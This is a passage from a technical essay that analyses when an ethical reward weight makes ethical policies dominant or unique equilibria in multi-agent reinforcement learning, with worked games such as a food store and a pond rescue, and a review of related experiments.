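Other equilibria can exist even when the ethical equilibrium is dominant. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road to a village, and two agents can move it only by pushing together. Pushing carries no penalty, and each agent receives an ethical reward of 1 once the road is clear. Pushing is best-ethically-dominant because it is better than standing still if the other agent pushes and makes no difference otherwise. At any positive weight, both agents pushing is a dominant equilibrium. But both standing still is also a Nash equilibrium at every weight, because neither agent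 can clear the road by changing only its own policy.

Theorem 1 in the 2022 workshop paper also claims that, slightly above the weight at which the ethical equilibrium becomes dominant, all Nash equilibria are best-ethically-dominant. The proof assumes that in any other equilibrium, some agent could gain ethical value by switching. This assumption fails in the fallen-tree game, where no agent in such an equilibrium could do so. The 2023 version of the theorem omits the claim.

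A weaker version of the claim is correct. Suppose the weight is strictly above w* and the agents are in some other deterministic equilibrium. Each agent's policy must then earn as much as its best-ethically-dominant policy would, because both are best responses. If the policy had less ethical value, it would need more individual value to compensate, but above w* the individual gain is always too small. The two policies must therefore have the same ethical value and the same individual value. So every deterministic equilibrium above w* is best-ethical in the sense that each agent acts as ethically as it can given what the others do. In the fallen-tree game, this includes the equilibrium where each agent stands still because the other does.

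To make the intended equilibrium the only one, the designer needs strict dominance. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call an equilibrium strictly best-ethically-dominant if each agent's policy has strictly more individual value than any other policy that is ethical against the others' behaviour. They require this only from states where the two policies choose differently, since policies that differ only elsewhere may well have equal value. Under this condition, each agent has a unique best response when the ethical weight is above the threshold, so no other equilibrium can exist. Their method for computing the weight assumes strict dominance. The fallen-tree game fails the condition because pushing and standing still tie if the other agent never pushes.

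That tie matters less in practice if the agents explore. Pushing is strictly better if there is any chance that the other agent will push, so a learner that has occasionally seen the road cleared has a reason to push. The example also depends on pushing carrying no penalty. With any penalty, however small, an agent whose partner never pushes would do better not to push, so pushing would no longer be best-ethically-dominant and Theorem 1 would not apply.

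### Opponents who act at random

The proof of Proposition 1 considers only deterministic policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that this loses no generality and cite the indifference principle, by which an agent that chooses at random in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it uses. The principle justifies replacing an agent's own random best response with a deterministic one. It does not apply to the opponents' policies, and a dominant policy must be a best response to whatever the opponents do.

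In a one-shot game, it is enough to check deterministic opponents. If an opponent cooperates with probability 0.3, the agent's N and D are averages of their values against a cooperator and a defector, weighted 0.3 and 0.7. The same weighted average gives w·D − N, so if it is at least zero against every deterministic opponent, it is also at least zero against every random one.

The same holds in a longer game if the opponent picks a deterministic policy at random at the start and keeps to it. But a stochastic policy in a Markov game makes a new random choice at every step, and the resulting value is not an average of the values against deterministic policies. The following game shows that this can make the threshold infinite.

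Two agents look after a village food store. At each step, agent 2 either opens the store or leaves it shut, and agent 1 either guards it or tries to loot it.

- If agent 2 leaves the store shut, nothing happens and the agents face the same choice again.
- If agent 2 opens the store and agent 1 guards it, the villagers eat at the next step. Each agent receives an ethical reward of 1, and then the agents face the same choice again.
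- If agent 2 opens the store and agent 1 loots it, the villagers still eat once and each agent receives the ethical reward of 1. Agent 1 also receives an individual reward of 1. Then the game ends.

Guarding is best-ethically-dominant for agent 1 because looting never increases agent 1's ethical value, and it forfeits all later meals if agent 2 would have opened the store again. If agent 2 never opens the store, guarding and looting both earn nothing. For agent 2, opening the store is strictly best because every delay postpones the ethical reward. The game is therefore solvable, and in its best-ethically-dominant equilibrium agent 1 guards the store and agent 2 opens it.

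Now suppose that agent 2 opens the store with probability e at each step. If agent 1 always guards, its value G satisfies

G = (1 − e)·γ·G + e·γ·(w + γ·G)

The first term covers a shut store, after which agent 1 is back where it started one step later. The second covers an open store, where it receives w at the next step and is back at the start one step after that. If agent 1 always tries to loot, its value L satisfies

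L = (1 − e)·γ·L + e·γ·(w + 1)

Solving both equations gives

G = eγw / (1 − (1−e)γ − eγ²)

L = eγ(w + 1) / (1 − (1−e)γ)

Guarding is at least as good as looting when

w ≥ (1 − (1−e)γ − eγ²) / (eγ²)

The table shows the result for γ = 0.8.

| Probability that agent 2 opens the store | Individual gain from looting (N) | Ethical loss (D) | Weight required (N/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.5625 |
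| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.085 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.0012 | 31.5 |

As e falls towards zero, the required weight grows without limit, roughly in proportion to 1/e. Agent 1 can profit from looting once agent 2 opens the store, but the village loses only if agent 2 would have opened it again. If openings are rare, the second one is far in the future and agent 1 discounts it heavily. The calculation with deterministic policies does not reveal this problem because it covers only a store that opens at every opportunity and one that never opens (e = 0), where looting brings neither gain nor loss. It therefore gives a threshold of 0.5625.

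Therefore, if opponents may act at random, no finite weight makes guarding dominant, and Theorem 1 fails for this game. The theorem still holds if "whatever the others do" means "whichever deterministic policies the others follow". The equilibrium holds in both cases at any weight from 0.5625 upwards, because agent 2 always opens the store in equilibrium and agent 1 then has no reason to deviate. Above 0.5625 it is the only equilibrium, deterministic or stochastic, because opening is still strictly best for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does.

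Opponents may act randomly in practice because learning agents explore. Suppose agent 2 currently prefers to leave the store shut but picks one of its two actions at random in 20% of the steps. It then opens the store with probability 0.1, and agent 1 needs a weight of 3.4 to prefer guarding. This should be temporary, since agent 2 has an incentive to learn to open the store, but it could last if agent 2 is badly trained or is someone else's software.

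High weights still limit how much agent 1 can gain by looting. Whatever the value of e, looting raises its total reward by at most about 0.03 at w = 10 and about 0.003 at w = 100. More generally, if the policy is best-ethically-dominant against random opponents too, a high enough weight makes ethical behaviour approximately dominant. For any positive margin, there is a finite weight at which no deviation gains more than that margin against any opponents. Wherever N is at least as large as the margin, D is positive. Because the opponents' policies form a closed and bounded set on which N and D are continuous, D also stays above some fixed positive value there. A large enough weight therefore outweighs every gain of that size.

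A finite weight makes a policy dominant if the policy is strictly best-ethically-dominant against all opponents, including random ones. The threshold can be infinite only if N stays positive while D shrinks towards zero. Strictness rules this out because it makes N negative wherever D is zero and, by continuity, also when D is close to zero. In the food-store game, for example, the designer could pay agent 1 an individual wage of 0.01 for every step of guarding, which makes guarding strictly better even if the store never opens. The hardest opponent is then one that opens the store with a probability of about 0.026, and a weight of 5.9 is enough against every opponent. Against deterministic opponents alone, the threshold would be 0.54.

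Another remedy is to give agent 1 an ethical reward of −1 whenever it tries to loot, whether or not the store is open. The ethical loss then no longer depends on a second opening, and a weight of 0.34 is enough against every opponent, random or not.

### What determines the size of the weight

The ratio N/D is large if the agent can gain a lot individually or if the ethical loss is small. The individual gain has a simple upper limit. If R0 always lies between a lowest value Rmin and a highest value Rmax, two policies can differ by at most Rmax − Rmin at each step, and the discounted sum of these differences is at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). Writing Dmin for the smallest positive ethical loss in any case, one gets

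w* ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) / ((1 − γ)·Dmin)

In the gathering game of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the individual reward per step ranges from −2, for a hungry agent that donates an apple, to +1, for a well-fed agent that picks one. With γ = 0.8, an agent can gain at most 3/0.2 = 15 by switching policy. Dmin is much harder to determine, because it depends on the least consequential ethical lapse possible anywhere in the game.

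Both quantities depend on the units the designer uses for the rewards. Multiplying all individual rewards by 10 multiplies the threshold by 10, while doing the same to all ethical rewards divides it by 10. The weight alone therefore doesn't measure how strongly a designer values ethical behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues discuss an objection by Vamplew and colleagues that behaviour learned from a weighted sum depends heavily on the relative scale of the rewards. This is a serious problem when the ethical goal has priority over everything else, as when a robot sent to buy something should never steal it. Computing the threshold answers the objection, because the threshold is calculated from the rewards at whatever scale the designer has used.

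Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) prove that rescaling the penalties by one positive factor and the bonuses by another does not change which policies are ethical or which are best-ethically-dominant. In their gathering game, the bonus for a donation is 0.7, and they note that 2.34 would have led to the same equilibria once the weight had been recomputed. The relative size of penalties and bonuses does not matter here because an ethical policy maximises both at once. It would matter in a game where no policy does.

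Delay also raises the threshold. Suppose an agent gains an individual reward of 1 now and receives an ethical penalty of 1 after T steps. The penalty is worth only γᵀ today, so deterring the agent requires

w ≥ 1/γᵀ

| Discount factor | Penalty after 10 steps | Penalty after 20 steps | Penalty after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 87 | about 70,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

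An agent that discounts the future heavily will therefore ignore distant harm unless the weight is very large. Only the delay between the gain and the penalty matters, because postponing both by the same number of steps shrinks N and D by the same factor. Potential-based rewards used to speed up learning would not help, because they leave every N and D unchanged. The designer has to move the penalty closer to the act, as with the penalty for looting.

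A more far-sighted agent can need a higher weight. If a single ethical penalty of 1 produces an individual gain of 1 at that step and every later one, N is 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold rises from 5 at γ = 0.8 to 100 at γ = 0.99.

In the public civility game, discounting can raise or lower the ethical weight needed. The published values fit a discount factor of 0.7. The bonus of 10 for using the bin comes four steps after the first, so it adds only 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4 to the ethical value. If it came immediately and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to about 0.2. Throwing the garbage, with an individual gain of 4.08 and an ethical loss of 20, would then take a higher weight to deter than ignoring the bin. In the two-agent version of the game, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find thresholds of 0.7 for the agent on the right and 0.49 for the agent on the left. Both earn the same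 bonus at the same time, but the left agent starts one cell further from its goal. It receives its individual reward of 20 one step later, so the delay from the detour reduces that reward's present value by less. If both agents share one weight, the designer has to use the higher threshold, which gives the left agent more incentive than it needs.

Chance raises the threshold in a similar way. If a violation leads to ethical harm only one time in a hundred, D is a hundredth of the full penalty and the threshold is a hundred times higher. In the gathering game, an empty tree has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step. At γ = 0.8, a bonus that depends on that apple is therefore worth on average only a sixth of its nominal size while the tree is empty. The threshold stays finite in these cases because the environment fixes the probabilities in advance, whereas the opponent in the food-store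 game could make its probability arbitrarily small.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the lowest sufficient weight because an excessive one could lead agents to disregard their individual objective and could jeopardise their learning. In theory, this does not happen, since a best-ethically-dominant policy is the right choice at every weight above the threshold, but learning agents work with estimates. Suppose two ethical policies differ by 0.1 in individual value, and an agent's estimate of their ethical value is off by 0.01. At w = 1, the error is too small to affect the choice between them. At w = 1,000, it shifts the total by 10, far more than the 0.1 difference. The agent may then behave ethically but pursue its own goal badly.

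### Why a finite set of choices matters

The threshold exists because a finite game has a largest ratio N/D. With a continuous choice, there may be no largest ratio even for a single agent. Suppose an agent draws an amount x of water from a shared well, where x can be any number from 0 to 1. Its individual value is √x and its ethical value is −x, so the only ethical choice is to draw nothing. The agent maximises

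√x − w·x

The derivative, 1/(2√x) − w, is zero at

x = 1/(4w²)

for any weight of at least 1/2. The agent draws 0.25 at w = 1 and 0.0025 at w = 10, but it never draws nothing, however high the weight. Compared with abstaining, drawing x gains √x and loses x, a ratio of 1/√x that grows without limit as x approaches zero.

If the designer allows only multiples of 0.01, the smallest possible violation has a ratio of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so any weight above 10 makes the agent abstain. With multiples of 0.0001, the threshold is 100. The threshold rises as the grid becomes finer because the first drop of water has an infinite marginal benefit. If the individual value were x instead of √x, any weight above 1 would be enough, even with continuous amounts.

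In both versions of the well, the designer tries to give the ethical value lexicographic priority by using a finite weight. Since at least the 1980s, operations researchers have studied weights that can replace a strict order of priorities. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) is about characterising and computing these weights. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) presents relationships and counterexamples for strict priorities, also called preemptive priorities.

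Plotting each policy of a single agent as a point, with individual value on the horizontal axis and ethical value on the vertical axis, shows when the substitution works. In a finite environment with a fixed starting state, the attainable points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The best-ethical policy is the right-hand end of the top edge, or the top corner if the highest point is unique. From there, the boundary slopes down towards policies with more individual and less ethical value. Because the polygon has finitely many corners, the first downward edge has a definite slope, which determines the threshold. In the public civility game, this edge runs from using the bin to ignoring it, which gains 1.68 of individual value and loses 2.4 of ethical value.

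Weighted sums can select only policies on the outer boundary of the attainable set, a well-known weakness when a designer wants a compromise that lies elsewhere. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that this limitation does not matter here, because an ethical policy maximises the ethical value and so is always on the boundary. For the well, the boundary is a curve that becomes flat at its highest point. A small step along the curve from that point gains individual value and loses almost no ethical value, so a weighted sum with a finite weight always selects a point slightly below the highest one.

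Optimisation theorists describe the difference in terms of Pareto optima, which are outcomes where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A Pareto optimum is proper if the rate at which one objective can be exchanged for another is bounded. Drawing no water is Pareto optimal but not proper. In *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin explain how lexicographic optimisation differs from optimisation restricted to proper Pareto optima. They surveyed earlier work and found no generally applicable method for solving lexicographic problems, which they attributed to the lack of an adequate mathematical theory.

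Even in a finite environment, a weighted sum can match a lexicographic ranking's choice of best policy but not its full order. Suppose an agent can idle, gather an apple for itself or donate one. Idling earns nothing, gathering has an individual value of 1, and donating has an ethical value of 1. Any ethical weight w above 1 makes donating the best choice. A policy that donates with probability δ and otherwise idles ranks above gathering under a strict ethical priority for every positive δ. The weighted sum agrees only if w·δ > 1, so any finite w gives a different ranking when δ is at most 1/w.

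In the food-store game, agent 1's two main policies are guarding and looting, and agent 2 can randomise over whether to open the store. The less often agent 2 opens it, the smaller the difference in ethical reward between guarding and looting becomes relative to the difference in individual reward. Every finite weight is therefore too low for some policy of agent 2. This problem does not arise with a single agent, which only needs to identify its best policy.

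## Games in which no ethical policy is dominant

The theorem about finite weights applies only if each agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, is ethically best and, among the ethically best policies, best for the agent. In many moral situations no such policy exists, because the right act depends on what others are doing. For example, a passer-by should wade into a pond to save a child if nobody else is going in, but if somebody else is already wading in, a second rescuer gets wet without helping. A high ethical weight can still make good outcomes stable in such games. But there may be several stable outcomes, not all of them good, and the weight doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

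### A rescue game

Two agents pass a pond where a child is drowning, and they simultaneously choose whether to help or stay out. Helping lowers an agent's individual reward by 1. One helper is enough to rescue the child, and a rescue gives each agent an ethical reward of 1. Each agent's total payoff is as follows.

| | Other helps | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Help | w − 1 | w − 1 |
| Stay out | w | 0 |

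Helping is ethically-dominant because it secures the ethical reward whatever the other agent does. But it is not best-ethically-dominant, because when the other agent helps, staying out is just as ethical and requires no sacrifice. Staying out is not best-ethically-dominant either, because the child drowns if the other agent also stays out.

Below w = 1, staying out is dominant. Above w = 1, neither action is dominant, and each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Game A had a similar range of weights, but there a higher weight eventually made cooperation dominant. No weight can do that here, because an agent that stays out while the other helps gets 1 more in self-interested reward and loses no ethical value.

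The game has two deterministic equilibria above w = 1, each with one rescuer. Both are best-ethical, and they are as good as the designer could wish, since the child survives and only one agent pays for it. In a third equilibrium the agents choose at random. If the other agent stays out with probability q, helping and staying out are equally good when

w − 1 = w·(1 − q), that is, when q = 1/w

Both agents stay out with probability 1/w², and then the child drowns. The table compares the outcomes.

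| | No rescuer | One rescuer | Two rescuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either deterministic equilibrium | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random equilibrium, w = 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Random equilibrium, w = 10 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The random equilibrium exists at every ethical weight above 1, but it is not best-ethical, because the only ethical reply to an agent that might stay out is to help every time. A higher weight makes this equilibrium safer, but mainly by making it more likely that both agents enter the water.

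In the random equilibrium, the rescue is more likely to fail when there are more bystanders. With n agents, each agent is indifferent when the probability that all the others stay out is 1/w. Each therefore stays out with probability w^(−1/(n−1)), and the rescue fails with probability w^(−n/(n−1)).

| Number of agents | Failure at w = 2 | Failure at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 35% | 3.2% |
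| 5 | 42% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 46% | 7.7% |

As the number of agents grows, each has more reason to expect that someone else will help. To keep the failure rate at 1%, the designer needs a weight of 10 with two agents and about 63 with ten.

Differences between the agents can remove the problem if the weight is not too high. Suppose one agent swims well, so helping reduces its self-interested reward by only 0.5, compared with 1 for the other agent. At w = 0.8, the poor swimmer always stays out and the good swimmer's best reply is to help, so the only equilibrium is a certain rescue. At w = 1.5, the poor swimmer is also willing to help if the other won't, and the game again has three equilibria. In the one where the agents randomize, the rescue fails 22% of the time. A designer could get the same benefit from two identical agents by giving one a weight above 1 and the other a weight below 1, but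 the agents would then no longer share a common weight.

### Rewarding the act or the outcome

The rescue game rewards an outcome, the child's survival. The designer could instead reward the act, giving 1 to each agent that helps and 0 to one that stays out. Helping then earns w − 1 and staying out earns 0, whatever the other agent does. Helping is best-ethically-dominant, and when w > 1 it is strictly dominant in the weighted game, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to help. The disadvantage is that both always go in when one would be enough. With ten agents, all ten would go in and be rewarded, though nine of them would not be needed.

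Combining the two rewards doesn't avoid this. If an agent receives a for helping and b for the child's survival, helping is dominant only if w·a is at least 1. The value of b doesn't affect this condition, because an agent receives b anyway when the other agent helps.

An outcome reward can fit the published definitions, in which the ethical reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, if it enters through the next state. Suppose the agents' choices lead to a state in which the child is either safe or dead, and every agent receives an ethical reward of 1 for any action in the safe state. This reward depends on the state alone and treats all agents equally. The only change from the one-step game is that the reward arrives one step later. With a discount factor of 0.8, helping becomes worthwhile at w = 1.25 instead of 1, and the random equilibrium at w = 10 fails 1.6% of the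 time.

This construction meets the formal conditions but fits their stated purpose only loosely, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the positive part of the ethical reward as a bonus for praiseworthy actions. Their example is rescuing a drowning person, which suggests a reward for the act. But they also say they focus on environments where only some of the agents need to intervene, such as a shallow pond where one agent can save a child, and the Cleanup Game, where a few apple gatherers occasionally stop to repair the water supply. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile in the rescue game. The theorem applies if the designer rewards the act, but then every agent intervenes; it does not apply if the designer rewards the outcome, which needs only one agent to intervene.

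A reward for the act does not guarantee dominance in a longer game either. Suppose one agent stands at the edge of the pond and the other is some way off. The near agent can dive at once. If it doesn't, the far agent can reach the child at the next step, but only if it started running immediately. Diving and running each reduce the agent's reward by 1, and the agent that pulls the child out gets the ethical reward. Diving is dominant for the near agent when the ethical weight w exceeds 1. The far agent has no dominant policy when w exceeds 1/γ, because running is worthwhile only if the near agent fails to dive.

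This game still has only one equilibrium at such weights. The near agent dives whatever the far agent does, so the far agent does best by continuing its walk. The lack of a dominant policy is therefore a problem only when the agents also have no basis for predicting what the others will do.

### A weaker goal and the public civility game

In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, the first paper in this line of research, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) define a sequential moral dilemma as a Markov game that has an ethical joint policy but also at least one unethical Nash equilibrium. They consider the dilemma solved when the agents learn an ethical equilibrium, and do not require ethical policies to be dominant. They propose to ensure that agents learn such an equilibrium by choosing penalties and bonuses that leave no unethical equilibrium.

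They give a simple sufficient test. For each agent, the designer finds the value of its best ethical response when the others' behaviour makes being ethical least rewarding, and compares it with the value of its best unethical policy in the most favourable case. If the ethical value is higher for every agent, an unethical policy can never be a best response, so every equilibrium is ethical.

With deterministic policies, the rescue game passes this test when w > 1. An ethical agent does worst when the other agent stays out, which leaves it with w − 1. An agent is unethical only if it stays out when the other does too, which gives it 0. So the weaker goal can be met in this game, although no ethical policy is dominant.

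If agents can use random policies, the game fails the test at every weight. When the other agent stays out with a tiny probability, an agent that stays out is strictly speaking unethical, yet it earns almost w, which is more than w − 1. The game should fail, because its random equilibrium is unethical and stable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2020) conclude that suitable penalties and bonuses can solve any sequential moral dilemma. The rescue game shows that this conclusion requires restricting agents to deterministic policies.

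Their experiment used the public civility game, in which agents encounter garbage on their path. They calculated what each agent earns, excluding ethical rewards, if both push the garbage out of their way without regard for the other, if both take it to the bin, or if one does each. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

| | Other uses the bin | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bin | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
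| Do not use it | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

Both agents earn slightly more when neither uses the bin than when both do, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that uses the bin lowers its own reward by 1.08 whatever the other does (6.38 − 5.30 or 5.45 − 4.37). If the ethical reward for using it does not depend on the other agent either, there is a single threshold between these two policies, and no range of weights has several equilibria. An ethical advantage of just over 1.08 is then enough to make using the bin the better policy, whereas the sufficient test requires more than 6.38 − 4.37 = 2.01.

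Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents with Q-learning in three versions of the game. The first had no ethical reward, the second had only the penalty for throwing garbage at the other agent, and the third added the bonus for using the bin. They repeated each version 300 times, with 3,000 episodes of training and 1,000 of testing.

| | Average time to reach the goal | Episodes in which an agent gets hurt | Episodes in which the garbage ends up in a bin |
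|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 3.68 steps | 63% | 13% |
| Penalty only | 4.05 steps | 0% | 45% |
| Penalty and bonus | 4.08 steps | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone stopped the violence, but the agents put the garbage in a bin no more often than they left it elsewhere at the side of the path. The bonus made them use the bin every time, with almost no further delay. The experiment confirms that simple learners find the ethical equilibrium when the incentives are strong and each agent's best choice doesn't depend on the other's. It did not test a game like the rescue game, and it used only one size of penalty and one size of bonus.

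### Which equilibrium learners reach

Research on stag hunts addresses this question more directly. In a stag hunt, two agents can each hunt a stag or forage. Hunting together gives each h, hunting alone gives g, foraging while the other hunts gives c, and foraging together gives m, with h > c ≥ m > g. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. An agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p prefers to hunt when p is above

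p* = (m − g) / (h − c + m − g)

If both agents start with expectations above p*, they hunt, see each other hunt and become more confident. If both start below it, they forage and become less so. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether changing one agent's reward can make the first outcome more likely. Their prosocial agent maximises

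(1 − α)·(own reward) + α·(partner's reward)

They prove that the set of starting points that lead to hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. If either agent's α is high enough, hunting together is the only outcome that learning can approach from uncertain expectations.

Their matrix experiments used h = 2 and m = c = 1, varied g, and set α at 0 or 0.5. Substituting these payoffs gives

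p* = (1 − α)·(1 − g) / (2 − g)

With α = 0.5, an agent needs half as much confidence in its partner as a selfish agent does. If g = −2, the threshold falls from 75% to 37.5%. Suppose each agent's initial expectation is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. The following table shows how often the outcome is settled from the start.

| | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on how fast each agent learns |
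|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the chance that the pair is bound to forage, but in more than half of cases the outcome then depends on the details of learning. The experiments trained the agents by policy gradient, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that earned more. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two in these experiments, but did not guarantee success.

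The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents in a network where each one hunts or forages with all its neighbours at once. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted when the other four were connected only to it, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to one another. They also tested a weak-link game, in which each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5, which reduces its own reward, and benefits in proportion to the lowest effort in the group. The players coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial and this benefit was large.

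In two Markov games on a 5 × 5 grid, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on what untrained agents were likely to find by chance. In the first game, a young plant is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant is worth 2 points to both agents. A single prosocial agent helped in this game, because agents moving at random often find a mature plant, and if one learns to wait for plants to mature, the other soon does too. In the second game, a stag worth 5 points to each agent follows whichever agent is closer and injures any agent that meets it alone. An untrained agent usually meets it alone and learns to keep away, so a single prosocial agent made little difference. Both games have a similar choice between a safe and a cooperative equilibrium, which suggests that a designer can't predict the effect of a reward from the equilibria alone.

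An ethical bonus for hunting would also lower p*, so these results are relevant to any game in which agents want to match each other, such as game B at intermediate weights. They are less relevant to the rescue game, because the proof for stag hunts requires both agents to prefer the same equilibrium, so that when one moves towards it, the other has reason to follow. In the rescue game, each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other gets wet.

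When w is above 1, the outcome depends heavily on how the agents learn. If two separate learners adjust their policies gradually and one happens to help more often, the other has less reason to help, which gives the first more reason, and they usually end up with one rescuer. But if the designer trains a single policy and copies it to both agents, neither can specialise. Helping then earns more than staying out when the shared probability of staying out is above 1/w, and less when it is below. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the random equilibrium, where the rescue fails with probability 1/w². The agents might instead repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's last action. If both start by staying out, both help in the next round, then both stay out again, and the child drowns in every second round.

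### Moral rewards in repeated dilemmas

Experiments with explicitly moral rewards cover more kinds of game. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of Q-learning agents play 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a volunteer's dilemma. Each agent could see what both had done in the previous round. In the volunteer's dilemma, two cooperators get 4 each, a lone cooperator gets 2 while the defector gets 5, and two defectors get 1 each. As in the rescue game, a selfish agent wants to cooperate only if the other defects.

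The moral agents received one of these rewards, among others:

- A kind agent gets 5 whenever it cooperates.
- A utilitarian agent gets the sum of both players' payoffs.
- An equality-seeking agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 that is highest when the two payoffs are equal.
- A norm-following agent loses 5 if it defects after the other has cooperated.

The definitions and payoffs determine which of these rewards make the right act depend on the other player. The kindness reward does not, since cooperating earns 5 in any round. If a designer added this reward to the game payoffs instead of replacing them with it, cooperation would be dominant in a single round of all three games once the bonus reached 1, well below the 5 used here.

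The utilitarian reward also favours cooperation in a single round of each game, whatever the other player does. In the volunteer's dilemma, this is because a second volunteer raises the total from 7 to 8. In the rescue game, a second rescuer adds only a cost, so a utilitarian would want exactly one. An outcome reward therefore leaves a coordination problem in the rescue game but not in the volunteer's dilemma, although economists often treat the two games as versions of the same dilemma.

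The other two rewards do depend on the other player. Two agents that always defect receive identical payoffs, so they are perfectly equal. They also never break the norm against defecting on a cooperator, since neither ever cooperates. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium with the highest possible ethical reward for both kinds of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defection also gives each player a higher individual payoff, adding either reward to the game payoffs would leave mutual defection stable at every weight. The equality reward would make constant mutual cooperation stable in a single round from a weight of 5/3, but increasing the weight would also give an agent facing a defector more reason to defect.

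The distinction between acts and outcomes is only a rough guide to whether an ethical policy is dominant. The norm against exploiting a cooperator concerns an act, but it still leaves the agents with a coordination problem because defecting is wrong only if the other agent has just cooperated. An ethical policy can be dominant only if the ethical reward favours the same behaviour whatever the others do.

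Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later studied populations of 16 agents that chose their partners for a prisoner's dilemma (*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, 2024). The agents were selfish, moral in one of the four ways above, or antisocial versions of the moral types, such as an agent rewarded for aggression. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type, and learned over 30,000 episodes. Tennant and colleagues found that some types of moral agents could steer selfish ones towards more cooperation.

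This supports the idea that a designer can influence learners without controlling all of them, but much of the effect may come from letting agents choose their partners. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier research in which partner choice led even purely selfish agents to cooperate, because defectors were less likely to be chosen. That incentive is missing when agents happen to pass the same pond, because they cannot choose one another.

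*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) shows mathematically that partner selection can promote cooperation only if the members of the population differ in how cooperative they are, since otherwise there is nothing to select on. It also finds that, when the randomness of learning is taken into account, agents concentrate in the long run at pure cooperation and pure defection. Selection can therefore make cooperation more likely, but defection remains possible.

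None of these experiments varies the weight of ethical against self-interested reward over a range, which would be the natural way to look for the thresholds and overlapping equilibria that the theory predicts. Tennant and colleagues train their moral agents on the moral reward alone. Their 2023 study varies a weight, but that weight balances equality against kindness. In 2024 they report that using bonuses and penalties smaller than 5 did not affect the overall results. This is expected when an agent has no other reward, because multiplying its only reward by a positive number does not change which policies are best. We can therefore infer little from it about how large a bonus has to be when it competes with self-interest.

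Experiments with language-model agents have so far tended to express ethical considerations in words. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had such agents play a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. The games came with or without a moral context, such as protecting privacy or producing goods cleanly, and with or without a risk to the agent's survival. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. One explanation the paper considers is that the public goods game allows partial contributions, so the paper also calculates a stricter score that counts only full ones. The result shows that a game's structure affects how these agents respond to moral considerations. But a moral context has no numerical weight, so the experiment can't locate a threshold.

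### When an equilibrium is enough

A designer could argue that dominance is unnecessary. In the rescue game, the outcome reward makes both one-rescuer equilibria stable, and either is better than the result of the dominant policy under the act reward because neither agent gets wet needlessly. If learners can be steered to one of these equilibria, the outcome reward gives a better result despite its weaker guarantee.

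The reply is convincing when the designer trains the agents together and keeps them together. Separate learners will usually settle on one rescuer on their own, and the designer can check the result before using the agents. The stag-hunt experiments also show that adjusting one agent's reward can be enough to help a pair.

The argument is much less convincing when different people train the agents, because an equilibrium is a property of a joint policy, and policies from different equilibria may not work together. Suppose each training run of the rescue game produces one rescuer and one bystander, and users pick agents at random from different runs. A quarter of the pairs will be two bystanders, who let the child drown, and another quarter will be two rescuers. These proportions stay the same at every weight above 1, because each agent has learned a fixed role. At w = 10, agents in the random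 equilibrium would fail only 1% of the time. Under the act reward, any two separately trained agents would both help, because a dominant policy doesn't depend on how the partner was trained.

If the agents keep learning after they meet, they may sort out their roles, though possibly only after some failed rescues. Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume that the partner can adapt. They warn that an agent is better off being selfish if its partner isn't adaptive enough, and that a prosocial agent may be exploited in games that are not stag hunts. Steering is therefore least dependable when the designer does not know how the agents learn.

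Sometimes the designer can restore dominance by assigning roles in the ethical reward. For example, the reward could go only to the agent nearest the child, for diving in. It would depend only on the state and the agent's own action. Above w = 1, diving is then dominant for the nearest agent and staying out is dominant for the other, so agents from different training runs coordinate and only one dives in. But if the nearest agent is faulty, the other has no incentive to step in. The designer could extend the reward to the second agent if the child is still in the water one step later. Both agents would still have dominant policies, but the rescue would be slightly delayed when the first agent fails.

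## Computing the smallest weight that suffices

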